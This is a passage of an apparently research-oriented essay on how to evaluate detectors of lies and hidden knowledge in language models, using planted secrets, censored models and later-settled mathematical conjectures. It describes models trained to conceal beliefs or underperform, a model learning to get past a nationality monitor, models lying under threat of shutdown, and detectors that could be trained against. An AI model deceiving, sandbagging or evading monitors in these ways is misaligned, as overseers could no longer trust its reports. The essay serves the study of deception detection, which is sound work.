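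The quickest way to produce a known lie is to ask for one in the prompt, such as by telling the model to lie about which country a city is in. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a secret, for example that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing it. To plant a false belief, they can train the model on generated documents from an imaginary world where an invented fact is true. But the testers know only what they tried to put into the model, and they still have to check whether the model learned it.

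### Censored models as a test

A planted secret may be easy to find even with a poor detector, because fine-tuning can leave a narrow and conspicuous trace. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore used models that nobody had prepared for testing detectors. Chinese developers train these models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or to make false statements about them. The models occasionally answer correctly anyway, which suggests that they know the facts.

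The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and asked Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning their methods and 90 for testing. They relied on GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored American model, for the correct answers. They split its answers into separate facts and kept those that appeared in at least three of 20 answers and that another model had verified, which left more than 1,500 facts.

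They also confirmed that the censored models knew many of these facts. A smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts in ten attempts at each question. After it was fine-tuned on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73%. The examples did not mention the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model the facts.

Questioning a censored model about its own response detected lies well when the question was in the third person. When the researchers showed the model its response as if another model had written it, the model judged the response's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking the model directly whether its last response contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. The larger model gave more false alarms, and the smaller one reported inaccuracies more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

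The probes learned from 306 pairs of identical statements. In each pair, the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The probes did nearly as well as third-person questioning on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one. These results are encouraging because the training statements had nothing to do with Chinese politics. However, the researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on the ten tuning questions, so the probes benefited somewhat from data on the censored subjects.

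This test is more natural than a planted secret, but its answers are public knowledge outside China, so a human simulator could also pass it. The labels are rough, because a response counted as untruthful if it had a low overall honesty score and mentioned no more than half the facts, regardless of how many it contradicted. An evasive answer could therefore be labeled untruthful without containing a lie.

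### When a false answer is a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why it is hard to tell whether a case qualifies.

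Behaviour that looks deceptive may be only a reflex. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it had just acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

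A model that says something false may be playing a role rather than lying. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who alone knows of a security breach under the White House. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". A novelist who writes a lying character is not lying to the reader, and Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

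The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the original prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its beliefs and its goals. In a conversation, the model can act only by making more statements, so when two statements conflict, there may be no independent behaviour to show which one it believes.

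Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think the proposals have value, but that none is sufficient alone:

| Proposal | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive | Testers still have to establish what the model believes, and role-play and changed beliefs cause the same doubts |
| Take the labels from the reasoning the model writes before answering | Testers would label as honest any deception that the model does not write down |
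| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Training sometimes fails to implant the belief, so testers must check for it as they would for any other |
| Study deception that arises in realistic tasks | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks at all |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | It may do so, but nobody can show this without examples of strategic deception |

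### Reasons for optimism

More optimistic researchers favour looking for statements that a model believes to be false. They argue that for many factual statements, experiments can settle whether the model believes them. For example, a model that believes Paris is in France should say so however the question is worded and rely on that fact when planning a journey.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie, even in role-play, if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They check this by sampling five answers to each question. They include role-play because a falsehood can mislead a user whether or not the model was acting. The definition gives clear labels only where the model answers honestly by default. For example, if a model always concealed the fault in the pump software, there would be no honest answer to compare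 its statements with.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) looks for knowledge instead of lying, which avoids the question of motive. The method adapts the concealed-information test that police use on suspects. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the activation vector at the end of each option. To get a direction, Dingeto uses questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the right one for each question, and averages the differences. On a new question, the model is taken to recognise the option that scores highest along this direction.

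Dingeto told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer, which served as the control. It also worked on models fine-tuned to underperform. When developers had used training to remove the knowledge, the score fell to about the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that no longer has it.

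The direction also seems to influence the model's answers. Adding it to the activations for a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. This is better evidence than decodability alone, but the direction could still represent expert opinion. Dingeto also acknowledges that a model trained to evade the method could defeat it.

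### Labels that changed on review

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to establish what models believed before testing them. They first asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief, then asked again under pressure. In one case, they told the model it would be shut down if its chess rating rose above 1,200, then asked for the best move. If the two answers conflicted, they counted the second as a possible lie. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 kinds of situation.

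OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of them changed. For cases in which a model might favour text presented as its own, 46% changed. One problem was that models often change their answers at random. If a model's answer happens to move towards an opinion the user has just expressed, comparing its answers before and after makes a random change look like deliberate flattery.

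Errors on this scale can make a good detector score poorly. If a random quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect detector that returned only "lie" or "honest" would match 75% of the labels in each class, and its AUROC would be 0.75. The revised labels are also uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of one human annotator on ten or fewer examples of each kind, and the two agreed on 60% to 100% of the examples of each kind.

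Using the revised labels, they fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on one way of falsely claiming inability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each situation.

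A model may also have been unable to recognise some of its lies. In one setting, a star marked the right answer in each example, and the model then chose a wrong answer because that answer had a star. Its explanation gave only other reasons. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie, but suggest that the model may not have had access to the real cause of its choice. If so, it was not concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report a cause it could not detect.

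A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 by answering simple questions about whether it had lied, with no special training. This fits Casademunt's results and supports her team's suggestion that lie detection "may be a surprisingly easy problem". But some scenarios explicitly told the model to lie, which makes the lie obvious to anyone who can read the instructions.

### Lies trained into a model

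Cooney and colleagues doubted that most earlier test models believed the opposite of what they said, and set a stricter standard for their own models. Many of the earlier models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without special training. The ordinary version falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions in three datasets covering hidden goals, training in concealment and gaming evaluations. A confession from a specially trained version is therefore weak evidence that the training worked. Polygraph research has a similar problem with false confessions.

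Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 new models to hide something and looked for its effects on other tasks. One kind believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending, although nothing in the request indicated the user's gender. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the planted belief 78% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about underperforming. These effects are much better evidence of belief than a confession, because the training examples did not include those tasks.

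The researchers then compared detectors on prompted lies and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
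| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the first probe's balanced accuracy was little better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.75. Its scores therefore contained useful information that was lost at the chosen threshold. The researchers had set that threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, which was evidently a poor setting for the test models.

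A separate AI judge that could read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. However, the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which are the easiest cases for such a judge.

They acknowledge that this problem extends beyond their own design. To prove that a model holds a belief it denies, testers must already have some way of detecting the lie, so a lie that left no sign they could recognise would never enter the test. The results are compatible with using detectors as one of several tools for auditing a model, where even moderate accuracy can help. But current tests cannot measure how often the detectors would miss the best-hidden lies.

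### Plausible numbers from faulty measurements

Even with good labels, the measurement may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the threshold code of an earlier, widely cited probe study. That study reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but correcting the mistake reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

Reblitz-Richardson documents six such failures from a research programme on how models represent morality and refuse requests. One arose in a test of whether a direction in a model's activations belonged to a three-dimensional space that represents moral content. The test measured the length of the direction's projection onto that space, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). A low value would normally suggest that the direction had little to do with morality.

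As a check, Reblitz-Richardson measured directions already known to represent moral content, at the token where the model decides whether to refuse. They scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the cutoff of 0.557, which was the 95th percentile for random directions. The measure failed to detect such content at that token even when it was present, so a low score there was not evidence that a direction lacked moral content.

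The cause was that the activations at that token varied mainly along about 15 dimensions. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a projection of about √(3/n) onto a three-dimensional space. With 4,000 dimensions this is about 0.03, so a score of 0.4 would stand out, but with 14.7 dimensions it is 0.45. The same check is useful for a latent-knowledge detector. Before taking a low reading to mean that a model does not know of a fault, researchers should try the detector at the same layer and token on something the model certainly knows.

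Another failure occurred in a calculation that divided a signal among the parts of the model that contributed to it. The contributions should have added up to 1, but they added up to 3.05. The automatic check passed this result because it required only that the total be at least 0.90. The calculation had left out a step in which this model rescales each part's output before adding it to the rest. Including the step brought the total to 0.9999, and the check now also rejects totals above 1.10.

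Both checks are simple and don't require knowing the answer the experiment is looking for, but they catch only the errors they were designed to catch. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the list contains only failures that someone noticed, all from one research programme, so it can't be used to estimate how many others went unnoticed.

### What a planted test measures

A planted test measures how a detector responds to knowledge installed in a particular way. Cooney and colleagues showed that the method matters by giving models the secret about the user's gender through a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. The probe on the model's answer did poorly with both methods, so that detector already had trouble with this kind of secret, however it was installed.

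Collins's objection to calibrating gravitational-wave detectors applies more strongly here. Physicists have a well-tested theory of how a push on a mirror differs from a passing wave, but no comparable theory relates a secret taught by fine-tuning to something a model has worked out for itself. Testers could train a model to know about a fault in some pump software and to deny it. If a detector picked up that knowledge, this would be good evidence that the detector responds to facts people have taught a model to hide. But the model might represent the fault differently if it had discovered it by analysing the code.

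Testers can make planted tests harder by having one team train a model to hide a task while another tries to detect it. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers in San Francisco in February 2026, where those who considered how to test lie detectors rated this idea highest. Participants agreed almost unanimously that studies must explain how they establish whether a model is really lying. But only two of 16 voters wanted to require every study to report how its detector performs when models are trained against it, and several considered that a separate research question. Such contests would test whether a detector can withstand deliberate evasion, but the hiding team can plant only what its members already know.

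## Scoring detectors on questions that are settled later

A question that nobody can answer today may have a known answer next year. Testers can record a detector's reading now and score it once the answer is known. Nobody knows the answer when the detector gives its reading, so nobody can have built it into the test, as they could in a planted test.

### Questions that became checkable in 2026

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao explains it in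 *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so no map can reverse it.

Anyone can check this with school algebra. For example, the third number in the output is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which is 0 for the first point and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. Finding the map was far harder. About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to be zero, but three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables, like those that make up the map, have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the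 Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polyhedron in many dimensions grows no faster than some polynomial in the dimension and the number of flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI disproved it on 24 November 2026, 16 years after Kalai ran an online collaboration that failed to settle it. Nobody could check the result by drawing the polyhedron. An AI model told the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts that the smallest one in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the proof without having read it because it had passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

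The Hirsch conjecture would have been a poor separating question. According to Huiberts, some researchers expected it to be true and others false, and most would not have bet either way. A detector that followed expert opinion would have given a middling score, and a little noise could have made its answer correct. A better example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the prevailing belief since Paul Erdős first worked on the problem was that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. One of the company's models disproved this in May 2026. A detector that followed expert opinion would have returned "true" for the conjecture, which experts had spent more effort trying to prove than to disprove, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

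A useful test needs many such questions. The Decoder describes a website that lists about 1,000 problems posed by Erdős. About 380 had been solved by September 2025, and roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, each already written in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them with a budget of $50 each. The collection also records who proposed nearly every conjecture and when. In 2013, for example, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured an upper limit on the terms of one sequence, and a model proved that term number 550,172 exceeds it. A published conjecture is therefore a dated record of an expert's opinion, though often only one expert's, since most of these conjectures have probably received little attention.

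Forecasts have the advantage of a known settlement date. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 that had already resolved on the betting site Polymarket. Betting prices also provide a dated record of bettors' opinions. But a market that gave an event a 30% chance was not necessarily wrong if the event happened, whereas the Jacobian conjecture was false all along. Testers would therefore have to compare the detector with the market over many events, for example by averaging (p − y)² for each, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

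Exhaustive computation can settle the result of a game position under perfect play. Chess tablebases store these results for positions with up to seven pieces, which programs computed by working backwards from positions where the game is over. Testers could randomly sample positions from an uncomputed ending with more pieces, record the detector's readings, and then compute the results.

### A sealed test

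A test on such questions could have six steps:

1. Choose the questions, fix the exact wording of each, and set an end date.
2. Freeze the detector, including the model's weights, the probe, the layer, the token and the threshold.
3. Record a reading for every question and deposit the readings with someone outside the team.
4. Ask several experts, who have not seen the readings, for their own probabilities. Ask the model what it expects experts to say.
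5. Wait until the end date.
6. Mark every reading that now has an answer, and score the questions on which the experts were confidently wrong separately from the rest.

The exact wording matters because a loosely worded claim can be false for a trivial reason. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models on 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent papers. Some of the proposed counterexamples were objects that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. A detector that was right about the intended claim would be marked wrong on such a question. Writing the claim in Lean removes the ambiguity, but someone still has to check that the Lean version matches the intended claim.

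Testers also need to record what people believe before a question is settled, because this can be hard to recover later. Soon after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample existed, presumably because its training data ended before the counterexample appeared.

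Because an old model doesn't know answers that came out after it was trained, researchers can run an easier test by applying a detector to it once those answers are out. But researchers who know the answers may choose a layer or a wording that gives the right readings. Sealing the readings before the answers are known prevents this. LIGO's physicists take a similar precaution when they keep an injected signal secret from the analysts.

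Forecasting researchers already take some of these precautions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) preregistered its analysis plan and used questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) leaves a 31-day buffer after the training data ends and shows the models no outside probabilities. Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using them. In *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026), a model had to predict, as of April 2024, whether Tesla would reveal its robotaxi before 9 August, but it based its reasoning on an event in October.

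### How many questions a test needs

Suppose 1,000 questions on which experts were confident now have answers, and the experts were wrong on 20. The table compares three detectors:

| Detector | Right where experts were right (980) | Right where experts were wrong (20) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expert opinion | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| Follows the truth, with 5% errors | 931 | 19 | 95% |
| Always contradicts the experts | 0 | 20 | 2% |

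The detector of expert opinion has the highest overall score. Scoring the questions the experts got wrong separately reveals that it tracks their opinion rather than the truth. But a detector that always contradicts the experts would answer every yes-or-no question in that group correctly, so testers also need a separate score for the questions the experts got right.

Even the second detector is usually wrong when it disagrees with the experts. It contradicts them 68 times and is right only 19 times (28%), because a 5% error rate produces 49 mistakes on the 980 questions the experts got right. With a 1% error rate, it would be right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. If it called the pump software faulty after good engineers had approved it, the engineers would need to know which error rate applied.

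The 980 questions are enough to measure the detector's accuracy where experts are right, but 20 are too few to measure it where they are wrong. If the detector's error rate on separating questions is e, the chance of no mistakes on n independent ones is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 13.9%. With 100 out of 100, the bound is 3.0%. To get the bound below 1%, the detector must answer 299 questions without a mistake, or 473 with one mistake. If experts are wrong on 2% of questions, testers would need about 15,000 questions with settled answers to get 300 that the experts got wrong.

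The questions must also be independent. Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures in Adamczewski's collection, and a detector could get several similar ones right for the same reason. If the correlation between results were 0.3, the formula used earlier for repeated verdicts would make 20 questions worth about

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 3

independent ones. Three correct answers out of three leave an upper bound of 63%.

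### What researchers have tried so far

No published study appears to have sealed a latent-knowledge detector's readings in advance and later scored them on questions that experts got wrong. The closest, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), probed a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The model read news articles, reasoned in writing and predicted an event. The probes used its activations during the reasoning to estimate the chance that its prediction was correct, and these estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

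The probes also picked up influences that the written reasoning left out. When the researchers removed an article from the prompt, changes in the probes' readings correlated at 0.57 with the effect on the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning.

However, the researchers trained the probes after the events had happened, and did not separately score the cases where experts were wrong. The probes also estimated whether the model's own answer was right, which depends partly on how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across different questions, using a model's internal states from early in its reasoning along with question difficulty predicted success little better than using difficulty alone. Those states could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

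Other researchers have looked for errors detectable without waiting for the answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. People can't judge whether its evaluation of a position is right, but they know that rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change it. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move it had recommended. Letting the engine search eight times as much reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Looking specifically for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

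Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then checked whether consistency predicts accuracy once the answers are known. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit in a market with a standard $1 subsidy is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

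Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a profit of about 1 cent. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of nearly 6 cents because the measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and for some rules about conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy certain rules did not improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy, but it becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve by 2028. Researchers could seal detector readings and expert opinions on those forecasts now.

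### Objections to the test

The questions that get settled are not a random sample. Jenne and colleagues obtained 55 proposed proofs and 70 proposed counterexamples for 200 conjectures, leaving 75 unresolved. An AI model had rated the conjectures' tractability beforehand, and the average rating was 0.34 for those that later received proposed proofs and 0.26 for those that stayed open. No expert checked the proposed answers. Even if they were all correct and a detector was right on 95% of those 125 questions, its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 59% to 97%, depending on how it did on the 75 open ones.

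Choosing famous results after the fact would make this worse because announcements of AI breakthroughs do not list the other problems the models attempted, as Adamczewski points out. The answers also need checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) catalogues results that OpenAI released in October 2026 and marks those with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

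Testers can partly address selection by publishing the full list of questions at the start and reporting how many remain open. They can also check whether accuracy falls as questions get harder. In Adamczewski's collection, each tenfold increase in spending solved roughly another 10% of the conjectures, so the cost of a solution is a rough measure of difficulty. If a detector did worse on $100 conjectures than on $1 ones, there would be reason to trust it less on the unsolved ones. Steady accuracy would be reassuring but, as with radiocarbon dating, errors could still grow outside the tested range. Game positions and short-term forecasts largely avoid the selection problem, because testers can choose them at random and get nearly all the answers.

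A second objection is that the model may have had no view before the proof, or may have shared the experts' mistake. If a model believed the Jacobian conjecture, a detector that returned "true" reported the model's belief correctly. A failure on separating questions therefore does not show whether the detector or the model was wrong. Success is more informative, because a detector that is usually right both where experts are right and where they are wrong must be getting information from somewhere other than their opinion.

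Ordinary true-or-false probes cannot show that a model has no knowledge of a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a probe with a third category for such statements, which would let testers set them aside. Sarfati and colleagues could recover most of a model's final forecasts before it began to reason, which suggests that it often had a view from the start. A mathematical proof may take much longer to work out, so testers could use conjectures that the same model later settles by itself, and take readings before, during and after the work. They would then know that the model could find the answer, though a late reading might depend on the argument already written in the text.

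The hardest objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to questions about a model's intentions or the long-term effects of its actions. A model has no obvious reason to hide what it believes about a polyhedron, but it might have a reason to hide a plan. Friedl and colleagues proved that correct evaluations throughout training cannot guarantee honest answers elsewhere, and perfect aliasing creates a similar risk for a probe. There may never be a proof or outcome that settles a question about intentions. Long-term effects become visible eventually, but often only after people have had to act on a prediction of them.

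The pump software falls between these cases. A manufacturer could seal the detector's reading for every program its engineers approve, then compare the readings with the faults found later. A pump failure traced to the code would prove the engineers wrong, but a program could run for years without failing and still contain a fault. The test could therefore show how many of the discovered faults the detector had flagged, but not how many of its other warnings were false.

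## How knowledge in a model differs from a physical quantity

Regnault could assume that a hot bath had one temperature and would not behave differently because someone was measuring it. Neither assumption is safe for a language model's beliefs about the pump software. Detectors of model knowledge are also less varied than the methods Perrin compared, and developers replace the models every few months.

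### Whether there is one thing to measure

If a model has no single set of beliefs, two probes could give conflicting results and both be correct, each about a different part of the model. Regnault's comparability test would then reject good probes.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that something inside a model should meet to count as a belief. It can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column gives a difficulty they see with each standard:

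| Standard | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly true where the model should know the answers | On settled questions, "most Westerners believe this" matches the truth too |
| Coherence | Readings roughly obey logic and survive rewording | Many other properties, such as truth in an imaginary world, are just as coherent |
| Uniformity | One decoding rule works for every subject | The direction for truth can differ between "is in" and "is not in" |
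| Use | The model relies on the representation when it writes | Nobody knows in general how a model combines beliefs with its other information |

Earlier researchers relied on accuracy alone and were misled. Their probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

A human simulator might meet all four standards. A model's representation of informed opinion would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and available for every subject, and the model would use it to predict what people write. The standards are better at ruling candidates out than at confirming them. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if nothing in a model meets the standards, it would not be very useful to speak of the model's beliefs.

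A model may also have no view on a statement, whereas every bath has some temperature. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested this on 16 open models with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false. A probe with a third category, "neither", did much better. By the paper's measure, the directions for "true" and "false" spanned 1.93 dimensions out of a possible two, whereas opposite ends of one scale would span only one.

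However, a "neither" detector trained on invented names may only detect unfamiliar names. The statement "This program is correct" contains no unfamiliar words, so the detector could miss that the model has no belief about whether the program is correct.

Role-play raises the opposite possibility, that a model has several views. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters, including Darwin, and studied falsehoods the characters would have believed, such as that the aether carries light waves. They scaled probe readings so that the model's average was 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. They also presented each falsehood as something the model had just said and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

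The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The last kind, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, gives a model harmful views on unrelated subjects. The falsehoods in its row differ from those in the other two rows, and its probe figure covers only the falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

| Training | Rise in probe reading | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
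|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Fuller training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the lightest training, the model almost always claimed the character's identity, but it usually gave up the falsehoods when challenged, and the probe readings hardly moved. This agreement between probe and behaviour is good evidence that the model kept one underlying view while playing the character. After the fuller training, the model stood by the falsehoods about as often as the one trained on harmful advice, yet its probe readings had risen less than half as much. Whether that model believes in the aether depends on whether we judge by the probe or by the behaviour.

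The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests judging whether a measurement has found something real by how much it predicts. A thermometer gives each object one number, and the numbers alone predict which of two objects will cool when they touch. Wentworth contrasts this with a machine trained to copy what people report after putting a finger in things, which would automate the reports but be far less useful to science. On this view, researchers have to discover rather than choose which quantities are natural to measure. A probe fitted to human labels partly resembles the finger-copying machine, though its labels are at least facts that people have checked.

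The probes in the role-play study are weak instruments by Wentworth's test. The models trained on answers in character had about a 7% chance of defending a statement whose probe reading was one standard deviation below average, and a 27% chance if the reading was one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, so the readings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in what the models defended.

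A good reading for the pump software would predict many of the model's other outputs, such as what dose it expects the pump to give in a particular situation and which parts of the code it would test first. If a detector returned "correct" while the model predicted a wrong dose, that would suggest the detector was following the engineers' opinion. People could make this check without knowing beforehand whether the program was faulty. But a model that was hiding the fault could also falsify its predictions.

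Measurement can succeed even if its target is unclear at the start. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that tests of the sense of smell are genuine measurements because they face the same problems as physical ones and researchers address them by the same epistemic iteration. But researchers who test smell can control the substance people smell, while nobody can set a model's belief about the pump software to a known value without changing the model.

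### What independence would require

A researcher could look for the kind of agreement Perrin had by comparing a probe's reading with the model's own answer and a second model's verdict, but all three depend on human writing. Both models learned from much the same text, and the probe's labels record what people have concluded. If that text contains a mistaken idea about pump software, the first model may have learned it, the probe may correctly detect that the model learned it, and the second model may confirm it.

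Studies of AI judges suggest how large the overlap can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

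Choosing models from different families may not make them less likely to share errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model had an error consistency of 0.78, where 1 means that two judges err on exactly the same claims. Two Qwen models of different sizes had a lower error consistency of 0.52.

Not every study found so much overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic check work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, which the paper calls surprisingly low. How low this is depends on how often the judges err. Suppose the overlap is the number of items both judges get wrong, divided by the number at least one gets wrong. Two independent judges that each err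 on 30% of items would then overlap by

0.3² / (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3²) = 18%,

so the reported figures would be close to independence. If each erred on only 10%, independence would give 5%, and the same figures would show substantial dependence.

These studies tested judges, and probes may err on different questions, since a probe's result can differ from its own model's answer. It is also unclear how much of the overlap in errors comes from shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Its possible explanations include shared training, unstated conventions and overly literal reading of the instructions, but its data could not separate them. If a badly worded question causes the error, a judge trained on entirely different text might make the same error.

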